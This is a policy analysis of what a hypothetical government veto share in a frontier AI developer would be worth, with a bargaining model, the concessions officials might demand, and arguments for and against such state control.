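No government appears to hold a veto share in an American developer of frontier AI. Suppose one did, and the developer needed the government's consent to merge, issue new shares, arrange large financings, move its headquarters or legal home, or change its charter. How much the government could ask for in return would depend on how often and how badly the developer needed that consent.

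### How often a developer would need consent

Anthropic would have needed the state's consent at least seven times for deals it disclosed in 2026. In May it sold $65 billion of shares to private investors. On November 20 it completed its initial public offering (IPO), in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Nvidia and five other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same time, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The new charter that came with the IPO created a single share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

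The other three deals are financing agreements with suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two of them. Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent for its chips, at 9 percent interest, and Google offers $30 billion that it can tie to revenue targets. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips came into use.

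OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round (Fortune, 2026), which closed in March and valued the company at $852 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion*, 2026). In September it sought another $30 billion, then cut the target to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). A charter change could follow. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement to help its IPO.

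Mergers and relocations are rarer, although one leading developer, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX. It is hard to specify which decisions a veto should cover when the developer is part of a larger company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. A veto over share issues by Google's parent company would also affect its search and advertising businesses, but one limited to its AI laboratory would affect almost nothing, because the parent supplies the money.

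After a public listing, a firm needs a veto holder's consent less urgently. Shortly before its IPO, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it had ever raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It kept about $117 billion from the November sales, bringing its total to nearly $250 billion. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic could therefore refuse a holder's terms for a year or more without running out of money, which Basho never could. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, so it will have to raise money again unless its revenue grows very fast.

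A listed company also regularly issues small amounts of shares to pay staff or buy start-ups. Unless the list exempted these, the developer would need the holder's approval nearly every week. A listed company can also sell new shares within days when the price is high, but it would lose that advantage if the holder took six weeks to reply.

Listing also makes some concessions harder to hide. Outsiders know the interest rate on Broadcom's loan because Anthropic had to file the agreement with its IPO papers. A large government contract would probably appear in those papers too, but a promise not to criticise the government would not.

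The developer is most exposed just before its IPO. Semafor reported that Anthropic's coming IPO added to the pressure on it to settle while its newest models were offline in June. OpenAI has postponed its own IPO until the first half of 2027. It has said that some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company", according to Verdict, though that might no longer be true if the state held a veto share.

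### A hypothetical financing

Suppose a developer wants to sell shares to pay for a data centre that would be worth $40 billion to it. Without the government's consent, it can fund a smaller centre with expensive loans, an option worth $25 billion to it. The project does the government no harm, but blocking it would cost the government $5 billion in lost taxes and lost ground to foreign competitors. If the two sides bargain equally well, the hold-up part of the price formula is $7.5 billion. Subtracting $2.5 billion for what the government would lose by refusing gives a price of $5 billion for consent.

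| Case | Fallback ($ billion) | Holder's bargaining share | Price of consent ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 | ½ | 5 |
| Developer has already ordered chips it cannot resell | 10 | ½ | 12.5 |
| Developer has ample cash | 35 | ½ | 0 |
| Delay hurts the developer three times as much | 25 | ¾ | 10 |
| Delay hurts the government three times as much | 25 | ¼ | 0 |
| Chips already ordered, and delay hurts the developer three times as much | 10 | ¾ | 21.25 |

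The same veto over the same project can thus be worth nothing or more than half the value of the data centre. Anthropic after its IPO looks most like the developer with ample cash. A developer that has signed for chips and is struggling to find investors looks more like the one in the last row. Zinner notes that Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it expects to use it. Any developer that does this weakens its fallback position before it asks for consent.

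Even at a price of zero, the veto is useful because the government could refuse a project that would do it enough harm. In the starting case, it would refuse once the harm exceeded $20 billion.

Officials can seldom take cash, so they would look for something they value that would cost the developer little. In the starting case, the developer would accept any demand that cost it less than $15 billion if the only alternative was a veto. The table below gives rough judgements about what officials might ask for.

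| Demand | Cost to the developer | Worth to officials | Visible to outsiders? | Enforceable? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the models | Low | High | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of the weights | Very high | High | Rarely | Yes, on delivery | No |
| Priority service | Depends on spare capacity | Moderate | Partly | Yes | Yes, slowly |
| Dropped use restrictions | Varies greatly | High for the armed forces | Sometimes | Mostly | In principle |
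| Changed outputs | Low unless discovered | High for some politicians | Through testing | Poorly | Mostly |
| Silence from executives | Very low in money | High for some politicians | Almost never | Through the next request | No |

### Access to models or weights

Officials might ask to use a model, perhaps earlier than other customers or with fewer safeguards. Developers already let the government test new models, so granting this access would mainly take computing time and staff. If the government held its veto to protect national security, access for testing would be easier to connect to that purpose than access for an agency's everyday work.

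A copy of the model's weights is a much bigger demand. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer. An intelligence agency would value that because the developer could not see the agency's questions, cut off its access or enforce any terms of use. With its own copy of Claude, the Pentagon would not have needed to argue with Anthropic over terms.

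The developer would be giving away its most valuable asset, and thieves would have a second place to steal it from. It would also lose any say over how the model was later used, including further training that removed its safeguards. A developer might still turn down a $15 billion financing gain, because a leak could cost it far more.

Outsiders would probably hear about access for safety testing, which both sides like to announce, but not about a copy of the model on a classified network. The government could confirm that it had received the copy by running it. Nobody could be sure of reversing the handover, since the government could return one copy and keep another.

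Model weights go out of date. A government that obtained a developer's weights this year would want the next model's weights next year, and a veto over funding rounds would let it ask for them each time the developer raised money.

### Favoured deployments

When a developer is short of computing capacity, some customers have to wait. A government could ask to be served first or to pay less. The cost to the developer depends on how much spare capacity it has. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, if all its capacity was in use and each unit earned the same revenue, reserving 1 percent for a government free of charge would cost it about $670 million a year in lost sales. If it had enough idle machines to serve the government, the cost would be little more than the electricity to run them.

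A developer's loss from dropping a restriction on how customers may use its model is harder to measure in money. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use but kept the last two at the risk of losing contracts it valued at up to billions of dollars. Another developer might have given up those two to get a contract signed quickly.

The value of a developer's concessions to officials depends on what other suppliers offer. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer depend on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026). A government with that choice has little reason to trade a veto for better terms from one company. It has more reason if that company's model is clearly better than the rest at something the government needs.

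Outsiders can read a developer's published usage policy, but a government contract may have its own terms. Officials can easily check whether they get priority service. Dropping a restriction may take more than a new contract, because developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. The agency might need a separate version of the model.

These concessions are formally reversible, but an agency that has built its systems around a model will resist losing it, and Nunnari's experiments suggest that officials will treat their current terms as the starting point for the next talks.

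### Political compliance

A politician might want a developer's chatbot to answer questions about the government more favourably, or its chief executive to stop criticising government policies. There is no record of an American AI developer making such a concession in return for the government's consent. But the price formula gives some reason to worry about it, because the concession can cost the developer so little. Cancelling a speech costs almost nothing, for example, but a minister may value the executive's silence more than another billion dollars for the treasury.

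Changing a model's outputs is riskier for the developer. Customers who found out might leave, and some staff probably would. Outsiders can look for changes by asking a public model the same questions every month. But developers retrain their models often, and answers shift for many reasons, so outsiders might find that a model had become more favorable to a government without learning why. If an official had only hinted at what would be welcome, even the engineers who made the change might not know where the idea came from.

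Silence is even harder to detect, because outsiders can't see which speeches executives decide not to give. Journalists might notice that a formerly outspoken company had gone quiet, but the company could say its executives were too busy to speak publicly.

No court would enforce a promise to stay quiet, and under *Perry* and *Vullo* a demand for one would probably be unlawful in the United States. The share would make a contract unnecessary, because an executive who speaks out in March may need the holder's signature in June, and both sides know it. With a one-off approval, the same executive could speak out again the day after the deal closed.

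New management can retrain a model within weeks, but if developers kept quiet while lawmakers considered a bad AI law, speaking candidly a year later, after the debate had ended, would do little good.

### What the share would add to existing powers

The federal government can already do a great deal to a developer without owning a share, as Anthropic learned from the export controls, the Pentagon's ban and the threat to use emergency powers under the Defense Production Act. Even in an ordinary IPO, a company cannot sell the shares until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission takes effect. But the commission reviews what the company discloses, not whether the sale is a good idea.

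A veto share might add little to the leverage officials already have from their many other powers. Suppose the developer in the example already fears that officials will ruin its share issue by announcing an export control partway through. Officials could ask for something in return for holding off. If they also had a veto over the issue, they would still be offering the same thing, a completed share issue, and the developer would not concede more just because they had two ways to stop it.

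The threat of a veto is more believable than the threat of an export control, but this argument treats them as equal. An export control needs a security reason, makes the news and angers customers, including other government agencies. The government lifted its export controls on Fable within three weeks. Withholding a signature for a month would cause officials much less trouble, and few people outside the company would notice. A veto share would therefore be most useful for demands too small or too embarrassing to justify an export control.

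The share would also be harder to challenge than the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. In that dispute, the court in San Francisco could ask whether Hegseth had used the supply-chain law for the purpose Congress gave it. If the developer's charter said only that the company needed the holder's written consent to issue shares, a judge would have no stated purpose to test a refusal against. On the usual reading of Delaware's 2025 law, a state with a veto but no votes would not owe the company the duties of a controlling shareholder. The share would also last until the holder agreed to give it up, whereas the Pentagon can lift its designation at any time.

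Developers could still prefer a veto share with a published list of triggers to the present arrangement. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on June 2 asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 for officials who said the company didn't need permission. A company in that position has to guess what the government wants and what would happen if it refused. With a list and a deadline, it would know which decisions needed consent and when it could go ahead.

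That benefit would depend on officials giving up informal pressure, which a veto share does not require them to do. At U.S. Steel, the government had a written list of decisions it could block, and the commerce secretary still settled the future of the Granite City plant by telephone. A developer would need a second promise from officials to use their other powers over its models only through a published procedure, and the next administration might not keep that promise.

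The share seems to give the state real extra leverage over a developer that needs money soon, but only a little over one with years of cash. It would help most with demands that officials would not want to defend in public.

### Income, votes and vetoes

Few of the politicians and executives who want the American public to own part of the AI industry have asked for a veto alone. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) examines which kinds of public ownership share out the gains from AI and which strengthen oversight. The answer depends on whether a stake carries income, votes or a right to block decisions.

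| Arrangement | Income | Votes | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 percent stake for a public fund | Yes | Unclear | No sign of one |
| The Sanders bill | Yes | Half, for a company with ordinary shares | Yes, through the votes |
| The U.S. Steel share | No | A say over one director | Yes, for listed decisions |
| The special share of Anthropic's trust | No | Four of seven directors | Only through those directors |

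The 5 percent stake that Altman floated would go to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). The stake would mainly provide income. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed anything similar by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

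In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger measure, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). Companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax, as American Action Forum points out. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the public to own half, which would halve every existing owner's stake.

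Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its votes to block what it considered harmful to the public and support what it considered beneficial. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them, which would solve the drafting problem at Google and SpaceX.

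Half the votes would let the commission veto anything that needs a majority of shareholders, with no list of triggers to limit it. Its purpose, helping the American people, is so broad that almost any concession would count as related to it. The commission could reasonably demand cheaper chatbots, more jobs in Ohio or slower releases in return for approving a merger. The appointment method offers some protection because seven Senate-confirmed members are harder to use for a private favour than one minister, and they would not also control tariffs or defence contracts.

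The commission's votes might count for less at Anthropic than Sanders intends. The founders' single share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote no matter how many other shares exist. New ordinary shares equal to half the company would give the commission between 25 and 49.9 percent of that vote, and the trust would still choose four of the seven directors. The law would have to override the company's charter to give the public an equal say.

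A larger financial stake also makes a government's threat to block a project less believable, because the government would bear more of the loss. In the example, blocking the data centre costs the developer $15 billion. A government with 5 percent of the company would bear $0.75 billion of that, and one with half would bear $7.5 billion. The larger stake would weaken the threat when the government wanted a favour, but also when the project was dangerous.

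### Whether a state should be able to block

The best argument for a state veto is that nobody else outside a developer may be able to stop it from doing something dangerous. Anthropic's trust exists to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic explains that the trust's shares came with provisions requiring notice of certain actions, but notice alone can't block them. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If they decided to abolish it, merge with a reckless competitor or move to a country with no AI rules, the public shareholders would not have the votes to stop them, but a government with a veto could.

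With a veto, the state could also act before the damage was done. Officials imposed the export controls on Fable after its release, and everyone who used the model lost it. Vetoing a charter change would not affect customers. Developers have said that they need outside limits. Lichtenberg reports that in June, Anthropic warned that its systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, and joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards.

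Supporters of public stakes also make a democratic argument. Sanders says that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of AI by themselves. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of these deals overlook their civic benefits. On the political right, President Trump has come to a similar conclusion, saying of the AI companies, "You make them a partnership in this revolution."

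A veto share typically covers a list of corporate decisions, but most of the danger arises when developers train and release models. A developer could build something reckless with money it already had, without ever needing the holder's consent. Supporters could add training runs and releases to the list. The veto would then cover the dangerous conduct, but the holder could also trade it for far more, because the developer would need consent for every important product and would lose sales with each week of delay.

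Critics doubt that governments would use such power well. Adam Thierer writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technology brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style surveillance. Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) reports that Washington already owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and calls these stakes bids for control with no exit strategy. Past governments took such stakes to rescue failing firms and could sell them once the firms recovered.

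Control could also pass to the government's business partners. Jackson (2026), in *Of Golden Shares and Godwin’s Law*, recalls a company that Nazi Germany set up to acquire oil interests in occupied countries, which used special shares to promise German banks and oil firms future control. The comparison is extreme, but it shows that a state can create a special share to benefit its friends. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the developers, for their part, may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that profits from a company, or gets favours from it, has a reason to treat it leniently.

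That possibility weakens the safety argument most, because officials who can trade their consent for concessions may approve a project they should have stopped. Suppose the data centre in the example would expose the public to $25 billion of harm. A government that counted all of this harm would refuse, since no concession could make up for it. But the harm may come years later, and officials who care about only $5 billion of it would consent in return for a concession worth $7.5 billion. Supporters can fairly reply that without the veto the developer would have gone ahead anyway and given nothing. The public would be worse off only if lawmakers had relied on the veto and left out other safeguards.
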